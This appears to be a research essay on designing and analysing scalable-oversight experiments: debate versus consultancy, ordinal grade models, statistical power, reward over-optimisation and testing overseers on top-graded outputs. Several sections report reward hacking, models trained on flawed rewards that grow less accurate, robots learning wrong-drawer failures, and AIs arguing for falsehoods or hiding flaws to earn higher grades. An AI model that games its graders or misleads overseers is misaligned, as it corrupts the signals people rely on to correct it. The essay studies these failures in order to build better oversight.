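The October 2026 debate study by Carro and colleagues gives an idea of how large the effects of current protocols are. An AI judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them between two copies of a stronger model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044) when the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068) when it was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

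The evidence that debate harmed Claude's verdicts is nearly as strong as the evidence that it helped GPT-5.2's. With debate, GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 198 verdicts and changed 2 from right to wrong, while Claude corrected 5 of its 190 and changed 17 from right to wrong. The 95% intervals are a gain of about 2 to 9 points for GPT-5.2 and a loss of about 2 to 11 points for Claude. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired verdicts, uses only the verdicts that changed. Its exact version gives p-values of .007 for GPT-5.2 and .017 for Claude. The published values are larger because Carro and colleagues used Holm's method to adjust for the number of tests they ran. This method multiplies the smallest p-value in a family of tests by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

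To plan such an experiment, let $d$ be the true difference in accuracy and $\psi$ the share of outputs that overseers judge correctly under only one of the two protocols. The number of outputs that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

For a difference of five points, this gives:

| Share of verdicts that change | Outputs needed |
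|---|---|
| 7.6%, as for GPT-5.2 | 240 |
| 11.6%, as for Claude Sonnet 4 | 360 |
| 25%, as for people in the same study | 780 |

If each protocol had its own set of outputs, detecting a rise from 85% to 90% would take about 680 outputs per protocol. Pairing saves a lot of work when few verdicts change, but much less when many do.

A before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because people may change their minds just from seeing a question twice. Carro and colleagues had a separate group of 80 people question a single AI that argued for one answer, a baseline known as consultancy. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points among the 92 people who read a debate and fell by 2.5 points with consultancy. The difference between those changes is 18.8 points (95% interval about 2 to 36). The difference in final accuracy is 8.9 points (interval −6 to 24). The two estimates differ because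 the debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so the advantage of debate over consultancy is less certain than the gain from debate alone.

### The cumulative logit model

With grades from 1 to 5, the natural replacement for an accuracy rate is the cumulative logit model. It treats each grade as a slice of a continuous scale of quality, and a protocol as something that moves outputs along that scale:

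$$\log\frac{P(\text{grade}\le c)}{P(\text{grade}>c)}=\tau_c-(\beta x+u_{\text{output}}+v_{\text{overseer}}+w_{\text{grader}})$$

The left-hand side is the logit of the probability that the grade is $c$ or lower. The thresholds $\tau_c$ mark the boundaries between neighbouring grades, $x$ is 1 under the new protocol and 0 under the old one, and $\beta$ is the protocol's effect. The last three terms describe how the particular output, overseer and grader differ from the average.

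Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the new protocol has an effect of 0.8. For an average output, overseer and grader, the old protocol gives $P(\text{grade}\le3)=1/(1+e^{-0.5})=0.62$. The new one gives $1/(1+e^{-(0.5-0.8)})=0.43$. Doing the same at each threshold gives the full set of grades:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average grade | Graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
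| Old protocol | 18% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 18% | 3.0 | 38% |
| New protocol | 9% | 12% | 21% | 24% | 33% | 3.6 | 57% |

The effect multiplies the odds of scoring above any given threshold by $e^{0.8}\approx2.2$. If grades are independent, an experimenter needs about 77 outputs per protocol for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, or 97 if they count only how many outputs earn a 4 or 5. An effect half as large, about 0.3 grades, requires about four times as many outputs.

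As with strictness in the Rasch model, the same effect adds fewer grade points near the top of the scale. Average grades would therefore make the protocol look less helpful for good drafts, although in the model it helps all drafts equally.

The basic model also assumes that a protocol multiplies the odds by the same amount at every threshold. This assumption fails for a protocol that prevents both terrible and excellent reports, so the experimenter should compare each grade's fitted share with its observed share. If they differ clearly, the model can give each protocol its own spread or let the effect vary between thresholds. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) describes the sequential and adjacent-category models as alternatives. The sequential model suits grades that people reach one step at a time, and the adjacent-category model compares neighbouring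 grades, as the Rasch model does.

### Why 400 grades can be worth fewer than 50

The model includes random effects for outputs, overseers and graders, which means it treats those in the experiment as samples from larger populations. Leaving out any of these effects makes the result look more certain than it is.

Overseers usually matter most. Suppose five people use the old protocol, five others use the new one, and each of them grades 40 outputs. That gives 400 grades. But some people are generous and others are strict, so one person's grades resemble each other. If the correlation between two grades from the same person is $\rho$ and each person gives $m$ grades, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

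$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With $\rho=0.2$ and $m=40$ the factor is 8.8, so the 400 grades carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. Treating them as independent would produce a significant difference about half the time even if the protocols worked equally well.

Outputs cause the same problem, because the experimenter may have picked reports whose flaws the critic happens to be good at finding. Graders can cause it too, if one of them is strict or dislikes the style of reports that overseers wrote with the AI's help.

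Carro and colleagues used ordinary paired tests for single AI judges because the correctness of verdicts on the same topic had a correlation of at most 0.04. With about 20 verdicts on each of ten topics, even a correlation of 0.04 would increase the variance of an average accuracy by about three-quarters. But the test uses changes in verdicts, which may well be less correlated.

Random effects like $v_{\text{overseer}}$ only allow some overseers to be more generous than others. The protocol may also help some overseers more than others, so the model needs a random slope that lets $\beta$ vary between overseers, and usually another that lets it vary between outputs. If the benefit varies between overseers with a standard deviation of half a grade, the 95% interval from an experiment with six overseers extends at least half a grade either side of the estimate, however many outputs the experiment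 includes.

### The UK institute's framework

The UK AI Security Institute has published a version of this model for checking AI graders. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional researcher who grades 100 AI answers from 1 to 10 and wants to know whether an AI grader can take over. The model estimates both which of two systems gives better answers and how the graders differ. An interaction between grader and system can show whether a grader favors its own model family, and one between grader and question can show whether the graders disagree about particular questions. To compare protocols instead of systems, the experimenter can replace the system variable with the protocol.

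The model estimates each grader's strictness and pulls that estimate towards the average for people or for AI graders, most strongly when the grader has given few grades. This partial pooling would be just as useful for overseers, since we can learn little about a volunteer's strictness if they judged only four reports.

Dubois and colleagues also use the model to explain low agreement. In one of their examples, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which means the graders agree less than they would by chance. When they remove each grader's average strictness from the predicted grades, alpha becomes much higher, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. All the data are simulated, so the examples show that the method can separate these effects, but not how large they are in practice.

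The framework can also support the conclusion that two protocols are practically equivalent, which a non-significant result can't. The researcher chooses a range of effects too small to matter and checks whether the whole interval lies inside it. Dubois and colleagues mention a common choice of ±0.18 on the logit scale. In the example with five grades, 0.18 equals about 0.14 grades. Fitting the interval inside that range would take about 1,500 independent grades, even if the estimated effect were exactly zero.

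### Are grades numbers or ordered categories?

Many researchers instead average the grades. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue against treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers and recommend ordered-probit models, which replace the logistic curve with a normal one. They say a researcher who analyzes the data only as numbers has no sure way to detect the errors this can cause. In Kruschke's blog post on the paper (2018), the two analyses of ratings for a pair of films point strongly in opposite directions, and the ordered-probit model fits the ratings much better.

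Uneven spacing alone can't cause a reversal like this. If two protocols have the same thresholds and the same spread, the one with better underlying quality always has the higher average grade. Suppose instead that Protocol X produces reports with an average quality of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while Protocol Y has an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2. If quality is normally distributed and the thresholds are the same as before, X's average grade is 4.6 and Y's is 4.2. Y's average is lower because grades are capped at 5, so its best reports can't fully offset its failures.

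I think the average grade can be the right measure here. If the hospital gains nothing from a report that is better than a 5, it should prefer X. The average underlying quality depends on a scale that nobody observes, so experimenters who report it should also report the share of outputs at each grade.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) argues for ordinal models. Its review of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction found only 10 uses of cumulative link models, the family that includes the cumulative logit, compared with 54 paired t-tests and 61 Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Researchers often choose the Wilcoxon test because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. But it ranks the differences between paired ratings, so it still assumes that a step from 1 to 2 can be compared with a step from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso think debate about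 these tests has confused the shape of the distribution with the spacing of the grades.

In one set of real ratings, the choice between a linear and an ordinal model changed the conclusion at the 5% level for only one of the 13 terms tested. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, ran both kinds of model on 4,832 ratings of television captions. Their 216 participants, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, used a seven-point scale. The captions were either the broadcaster's own or came from speech recognition, with or without a delay. The term that differed was a three-way interaction between caption source, delay and hearing status, with an adjusted p-value of .056 in the linear model and .018 in the ordinal one.

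This is reassuring about main effects, but the conditions were favorable. Most of the significant effects were very large, and for caption quality no more than 21% of ratings in any condition were at either end of the scale. The exception was an interaction, probably because interactions depend on whether a gain at one part of the scale equals a gain at another. Neither analysis settles whether that interaction is real. Both models had random intercepts for participants and videos but no random slopes, so if delays bother some people much more than others, both p-values could be too small.

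For an oversight experiment, the ordinal model is the better main analysis, especially if many outputs get the top grade or the question is whether a protocol helps more with bad work. Standard software fits it easily. A linear model is a useful check, and its results are easier to explain to someone who wants to know how many grades the protocol adds.

### What the protocol changed

If the aim is better finished work, the outcome is the grade experts give the final artifact, and the model needs no further changes. When each AI draft goes to only one protocol, the model should also include the draft's grade, so that a protocol that received better drafts by chance doesn't appear to provide better oversight.

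An ordinal model can also handle refusals. If the hospital prefers no report to one graded 2, but prefers one graded 3 to no report, then "no report" can be a category between 2 and 3. The experimenter needs to know only where a refusal ranks, not how many points it is worth.

For verdicts, a higher grade from the overseer isn't necessarily better, so the model has to relate the overseer's grade to the experts'. If $e$ is the expert grade minus 3, the part in brackets becomes

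$$\beta_0x+\beta_1e+\beta_2xe+u_{\text{output}}+v_{\text{overseer}}$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures discrimination, which is how strongly the overseer's grades rise with the experts'. The thresholds serve as an intercept and show how lenient overseers are under the old protocol. The new protocol changes leniency by $\beta_0$ for a report that the experts gave a 3, and it changes discrimination by $\beta_2$.

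Suppose we test two AI critics and find these average grades from overseers:

| Experts' grade | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| With the first critic | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| With the second critic | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The first critic only made people stricter. They became more accurate about the worst reports and less accurate about the best ones, and the hospital could have gotten the same result by subtracting 0.4 from every grade. The second critic made people better at telling good reports from bad, which subtracting a fixed amount from every grade can't do.

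In the ten-output example, a straight-line fit predicts that a report the experts graded 3 would get 3.8 from Overseer A, who is lenient, and 3.0 from Overseer B. A's slope is lower than B's (0.77 against 0.87) mainly because four of A's grades are at the ceiling, so the gap is not good evidence that B discriminates better. The ordinal model instead overstates A's discrimination. A never reverses the experts' order, so a steeper slope always fits A's grades better and the estimate grows without limit. Estimating discrimination takes far more than ten outputs.

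Noise in the expert grades flattens the slope, just as it lowers correlations. In a linear model, grades with a reliability of 0.7 shrink a true slope of 1 to 0.7, which makes overseers look too generous to bad work and too harsh on good work.

Averages can hide changes like these. In another part of their study, Carro and colleagues told the judge, GPT-5.2, to start from either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate raised its accuracy from 86% to 99% when the belief was true and lowered it from 17% to 6% when it was false. Debate therefore pushed the judge further towards whatever it had been told to believe, but the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%.

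### How many outputs, overseers and graders

Experiments with human ratings are often too small. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers on language technology. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. They used several large datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary, then simulated experiments of this size.

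At the higher of two levels of variation, which was typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items gave at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is 0.8 grades. The invented protocol that raised the average from 3.0 to 3.6 improved it by only 0.6 grades, even though it increased the share of 4s and 5s by half. The earlier figure of 77 outputs per protocol was lower because it assumed independent grades. At the lower level of variation, 100 items still needed ten or more ratings each to detect a difference of 0.2 grades.

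Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they do find. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one of two chatbots, and a survey of 25 people has about a 30% chance of a significant result. A significant result in favor of the better chatbot requires at least 18 of the 25 people to choose it, so any such result overstates its support as 72% or more.

Their method works for almost any design:

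1. Choose the smallest effect worth detecting, and estimate from a pilot how much outputs, overseers and graders vary. Include how much the effect itself varies between them.
2. Generate an invented dataset with those values and the planned numbers of people and outputs.
3. Run the planned analysis on it and record whether the result is significant and in the right direction.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The share of successes is the experiment's power.

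A crossed design gives the most information for a given budget. Half the overseers judge reports 1 to 20 unaided and reports 21 to 40 with the critic, and the other half do the reverse. Every overseer then uses both protocols, and overseers judge every report under both, but nobody sees the same report twice. Half of each group should start with the critic, so that practice and fatigue affect both protocols equally.

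In this design, people may learn from the critic and keep looking for the same flaws when they work unaided, which would make the critic seem less useful than it is. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person only one debate, but that takes many more people.

Experimenters should also swap anything else that could favor one side, such as the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 74.4% of the time before the debates. After them, it was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. A study using only one order could therefore have found either a clear benefit or a large drop in accuracy.

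Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but if the number of grades is fixed, it is usually better to spread them over more outputs. A second grader reduces only the grading error, while a new output also averages out differences between outputs. What makes extra graders worthwhile is that overseers' time costs money too. The best number of graders per artifact is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of producing an artifact}}{\text{cost of grading it}}\times\frac{\text{variance between graders}}{\text{variance between artifacts}}}$$

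Suppose an overseer takes an hour to correct a report, an expert takes 20 minutes to grade it, and the two variances are equal. The formula gives $\sqrt3\approx1.7$. If both standard deviations are 0.7 grades, 100 hours of work buys the following:

| Graders per report | Reports | Standard error of the difference between protocols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.23 |
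| 5 | 37 | 0.25 |

Using one, two or three graders works almost equally well. Two is the sensible choice, because with only one the experimenter can't tell grading error from real differences between reports. The table doesn't include variation between overseers. If the protocol's benefit differs a lot from person to person, recruiting more overseers will help more than adding reports or graders.

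### How much of the gap a protocol closes

An improvement of 0.6 grades is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible. If $Q$ is the average score, the share of the gap between unaided overseers and experts that a protocol closes is

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{Q_{\text{protocol}}-Q_{\text{unaided}}}{Q_{\text{expert}}-Q_{\text{unaided}}}$$

By this measure, the model's help in the first sandwiching experiment closed 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY.

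The share of the gap closed is unstable when the gap between unaided overseers and experts is small. Suppose the averages are 3.0 for unaided overseers, 3.6 with the protocol and 4.2 for experts, each with an independent standard error of 0.1. The protocol closes 50% of the gap, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%. If experts averaged only 3.8, the protocol would close 75% of the gap, but with an interval of about 44% to 106%. Because the unaided average appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the experimenter should calculate the interval for the ratio itself, for example by repeatedly resampling whole overseers and outputs.

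The share of the gap that a protocol closes also depends on the scale. In the earlier cumulative logit example, suppose experts are two units above unaided overseers. The protocol's effect of 0.8 closes 40% of the gap on the underlying scale, 45% of the gap in average grades, and 34% of the gap in the proportion of outputs graded 5. None of these is the true figure, so researchers who claim that a protocol "closes half the gap" should state which measure they used.

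For verdicts, the expert level must come from an expert who didn't help set the reference. Suppose the mean absolute error is 0.9 grades for unaided overseers, 0.7 with the protocol and 0.4 for a separate expert. The protocol then closes 40% of the gap between unaided overseers and the expert. If the experimenter assumed experts make no errors, the figure would be 22%.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

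A graded experiment can measure many outcomes, including final grades, discrimination, leniency, missed critical errors, false alarms and time. Testing them all makes a false positive more likely, just as testing several pass marks does, so the experimenter should name one main outcome and use Holm's method on the rest. If a protocol has to improve two outcomes to be worth using, such as catching more critical errors without rejecting more good work, the plan should require success on both.

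Card and colleagues recommend writing an analysis plan before collecting human ratings. Preregistration means publishing that plan with a date, so that readers can compare it with the final analysis. The plan should include the statistical model with all its random effects, the planned numbers of outputs and people, and the simpler model to use if the full one can't be fitted. It should also include whether the experimenter will look at the results before the experiment ends, because stopping as soon as a result becomes significant produces many false positives.

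The plan should also include the rules for excluding people. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and where too many participants started with the same belief, they removed some at random. These rules are reasonable, but they affected about a quarter of the people recruited. An experimenter who chose among several reasonable rules after seeing the verdicts could easily move a p-value from .06 to .04.

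## Testing overseers on the best outputs, where training selects

Many oversight protocols are meant to produce grades for training an AI. In reinforcement learning, an overseer grades the AI's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly graded ones more common. People can't grade millions of outputs, so developers often train a reward model to predict people's grades and use its predictions instead. Either way, outputs that get low grades gradually disappear. The overseer's mistakes about how bad those outputs were then hardly matter, but mistakes about which outputs deserve the highest grade affect most of what the AI produces. Average agreement with experts weights both kinds of mistake equally.

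### Two overseers who order 99% of pairs correctly

Suppose the quality of an AI's reports is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Vera ranks reports perfectly except that she reverses the order of the best tenth, so her favorite has a quality of 0.9. Karl reverses the worst tenth instead. Each of them misorders a pair only when both reports fall in the tenth they reverse. This happens for one random pair in 100, so both order 99% of pairs correctly.

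The simplest way to select with their rankings is best-of-n sampling, in which the AI writes $n$ reports and we keep the one the overseer ranks highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the expected quality of that report as

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

Here $u$ is a report's position in the overseer's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and $Q(u)$ is the average true quality at that position. The term $nu^{n-1}$ shows how likely the winner is to come from there. With $n=64$, nearly half the weight is on the top 1% of the ranking. For Vera, $Q(u)$ is $u$ up to 0.9 and $1.9-u$ above it, which gives:

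| Reports to choose from | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of Vera's choice | 0.500 | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| Quality of Karl's choice | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.962 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

Vera's choices are best with 25 reports and then get worse. With 100, she does about as well as with 12. This is reward over-optimisation, in which selecting harder keeps raising the overseer's score while true quality falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says that training usually brings real improvement at first, after which performance often starts to fall.

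The same thing happens in the ten-output example. If we draw some of the ten reports at random and keep the overseer's favorite, breaking ties by chance, the average expert grade of the winner is:

| Reports drawn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 3.20 | 3.93 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Overseer B | 3.20 | 3.89 | 4.19 | 4.00 |

B's mean absolute error over all ten reports is half of A's, but all of B's errors are on the four best reports, where its mean absolute error is 1.0 and A's is 0.5. A gives all four a 5 and so chooses among them at random, which is better than reliably choosing the wrong ones, as B does.

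Over-optimisation can be severe in real training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between the 15th and 45th training steps, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the original. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

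### The theorem in *Chasing the Tail*

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effects of an overseer's errors under such a penalty. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the overseer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor for an output with a score of 1 is about 148 times the factor for one with a score of 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ makes training select more strongly for high scores.

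The theorem assumes that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the score is some function of quality, and that scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trained model's expected quality is then

$$\int_0^1 q(s)\,w(s)\,ds,\qquad w(s)=\frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

where $q(s)$ is the quality of an output with score $s$, and $w(s)$ is the weight that training gives to that score. Because the weight grows exponentially, errors at high scores count most. At $\beta=0.1$, training on Vera's scores gives an expected quality of 0.89 and training on Karl's gives 0.90. At $\beta=0.01$, the figures are 0.91 and 0.99. Zhang and colleagues also find that an overseer who ranks only the top tenth correctly and misgrades everything else can come close to the ideal result at moderate levels of training.

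The assumption about the spread of quality is fairly mild, because we can replace quality with an output's percentile. The assumption about scores is stronger. It rules out ties, so the theorem doesn't cover an overseer like A, who gives four reports the top grade.

The strongest assumption is that the score depends only on quality. Real overseers also react to length, tone and confidence, so they can give different scores to equally good reports and a high score to a terrible one. Gui and colleagues show that if an overseer's random errors are largest for bad outputs, choosing the highest-scoring of enough candidates can do worse than choosing at random, because the most extreme scores come from the outputs with the largest errors. So an overseer needs to be accurate about everything that gets a high score, including bad work that looks excellent, which a test on only excellent outputs would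 miss.

### Training on rubrics refined with great answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on rubric scores. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt. In most conditions, it then refined the rubric by comparing pairs of answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last condition drew great answers from a wider range of models. After training, GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model.

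| Answers used to refine the rubric | Correct on stronger pairs | Correct on weaker pairs | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

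The first two columns show how often the rubric scores and GPT-4.1 preferred the same answer. This agreement is low for stronger pairs partly because ties counted as wrong. The most useful comparison is between the rubrics refined with one good pair and one great pair, since both were refined the same amount. The great pair made the rubric more accurate on strong answers and slightly less accurate on weak ones, and training on that rubric produced a better model. With longer training, models trained on the less refined rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

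The last row fits the theory less well. Diverse pairs led to the best models after training, but to accuracy on strong answers 1.3 points lower than in the row above. With 1,000 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was deliberate, so that the rubric writer and the final judge would have the same preferences, but it means the win rates show only that the models learned to produce outputs that GPT-4.1 rates highly. Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, are better evidence. They rose from 0.291 with one good pair to 0.316 with one great pair and 0.351 with four diverse ones.

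### How well average accuracy predicts training results

An earlier experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) directly tested which part of the quality range matters. The researchers trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and trained language models on the other nine. A reward model's accuracy best predicted the result of reinforcement learning when the test pairs matched a top answer with a middling one. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of middling and poor answers. The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning applied stronger selection. If they are right, the quality band to test depends on how much training the developer plans to do.

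The result supports testing overseers on outputs high in the quality range, but it doesn't show that distinguishing excellent work from great work matters most. Overall accuracy was also somewhat informative, with rank correlations of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

Larger studies are more favorable to average accuracy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models in *RewardBench 2* and found a correlation of 0.87 between average accuracy on their benchmark and performance when choosing the best of 16 answers. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of the ranking were less likely to be correct than the average answer in only six combinations, all of which involved programming. Accuracy among the top-ranked answers predicted where limiting the number of candidates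 would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did so about equally well. Vera is therefore unusual, at least for questions with checkable answers and modest amounts of selection.

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict. When Malik and colleagues trained one language model with each of 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among the top reward models, scores on an older benchmark correlated negatively with results after training.

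Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an AI can learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every output correctly, if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the AI usually produces. The spread of a reward model's scores can depend on which AI produced the outputs, so an overseer needs testing on outputs from the AI that will learn from its grades. Tied top grades are an extreme case. *OSReward* (2026) found that AI judges gave almost every run of a computer-using agent the top rating for following instructions.

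### When success and failure rise together

Even a rising success rate doesn't prove that training is going well. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores images of each attempt. Most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise, so the reward model scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

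Training with the reward model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the reward was instead the simulator's record of success, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% of trials to 24% after training with the reward model.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a rule. An outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average score of the outcomes it could replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above the average attempt, so training made it more common. They used the rule to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Training raised such failures from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise them in the other two. The rule needs only outputs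 from the untrained model, so experimenters can apply it before training starts.

Rubrics can fail in a similar way if they omit something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges using a medical rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that after training, medical answers covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. Grouping the rubric's criteria so that answers had to meet them together recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

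### Rechecking answers rated flawless

A direct way to look for errors in the highest-graded outputs is to review them again. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues did this with ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". They ran CriticGPT, without its search over candidate critiques, on a large set of these answers, most of which did not involve code. Whenever it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers rated "flawless".

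The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. If it criticised a quarter of all the answers rated flawless, it would have exposed serious problems in 6% of the full set, the same share that second reviewers found unaided. The critiques may also have led some reviewers to rate answers too low. A fairer test would give the same criticised answers to two groups, one with the critiques and one without, and have experts settle the disagreements. Still, by either figure, a top rating from one reviewer was an unreliable sign of flawless work.

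McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models, but said it might not, because a critic can introduce new biases while removing some human ones. Training could then exploit any new bias that is consistent.

### Testing whether honesty pays

Outputs from today's model may not include the ones that training will eventually favor. If an AI is usually honest, an overseer who believes everything it says will be right most of the time, but training on that overseer's verdicts gives the AI no reason to stay honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their agent score difference is

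$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

The first probability is what the overseer assigns to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and the second is what the overseer assigns to the false answer after the AI argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. For the overseer who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

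Accuracy and this measure can favor different protocols. Suppose an unaided overseer gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 whatever the AI says. As above, an overseer who listens to the AI gives its answer 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. If the AI argues honestly 95% of the time, listening raises the overseer's average probability for the truth to $0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.4=0.78$. But the score difference falls from $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ to 0.29, so the AI loses less by lying.

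Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small experiment, which they present as a demonstration, with 100 school mathematics questions and GPT-4o-mini as the overseer. Debate gave honest AIs the largest advantage. Letting the overseer question a single AI gave honesty less of an advantage than leaving the overseer alone. The method depends on questions with known answers and on current models being able to lie convincingly when told to.

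For graded work, an experimenter could ask the AI for two versions of each report, one as accurate as possible and one that hides a serious flaw but looks as impressive as possible. If overseers give the accurate versions an average grade of 4.1 and the misleading ones 4.3, training on those grades would teach the AI to mislead, even if its normal reports are honest.

### Debate as a source of rewards

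Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way for weaker AI judges to label stronger models' answers for training. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two.

Where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones, because every accepted answer earns the reward. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. If the judge then accepts 20% of the wrong answers instead of 30%, it accepts 8 of them, and the share of rewards that go to wrong answers falls from 18% to 13%.

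Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a sample of transcripts with a critic, the judges who benefited did their own checking for 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts, compared with 16% to 53% for the others. The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit, so a shorter procedure with a single critique would probably work as well for labelling. These conditions are a plausible explanation, but they need more testing because they are based on only five pairings.

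No model learned from these labels, so the experiment doesn't show that they would still be better once a model was trained on them. The mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, in which debate delayed exploitation of a weak overseer, is more direct evidence on that question.

### How to run the test

1. **Collect more strong outputs than a random sample would contain.** Take many outputs per task from the model that will be trained, and add some from stronger models. Include the outputs that overseers rate highest as well as those that experts do, because the first group reveals bad work that looks good. Keep a random sample too, so that the usual averages are still available.

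2. **Report accuracy separately for each quality band.** Use pairs within the top band and pairs that set a top output against a middling one. Let one group of experts sort outputs into bands and another supply the grades for scoring, or outputs that were lucky with the first group will distort the result. Direct comparisons by experts are worth the cost here, since many of the best outputs will have the same grade.

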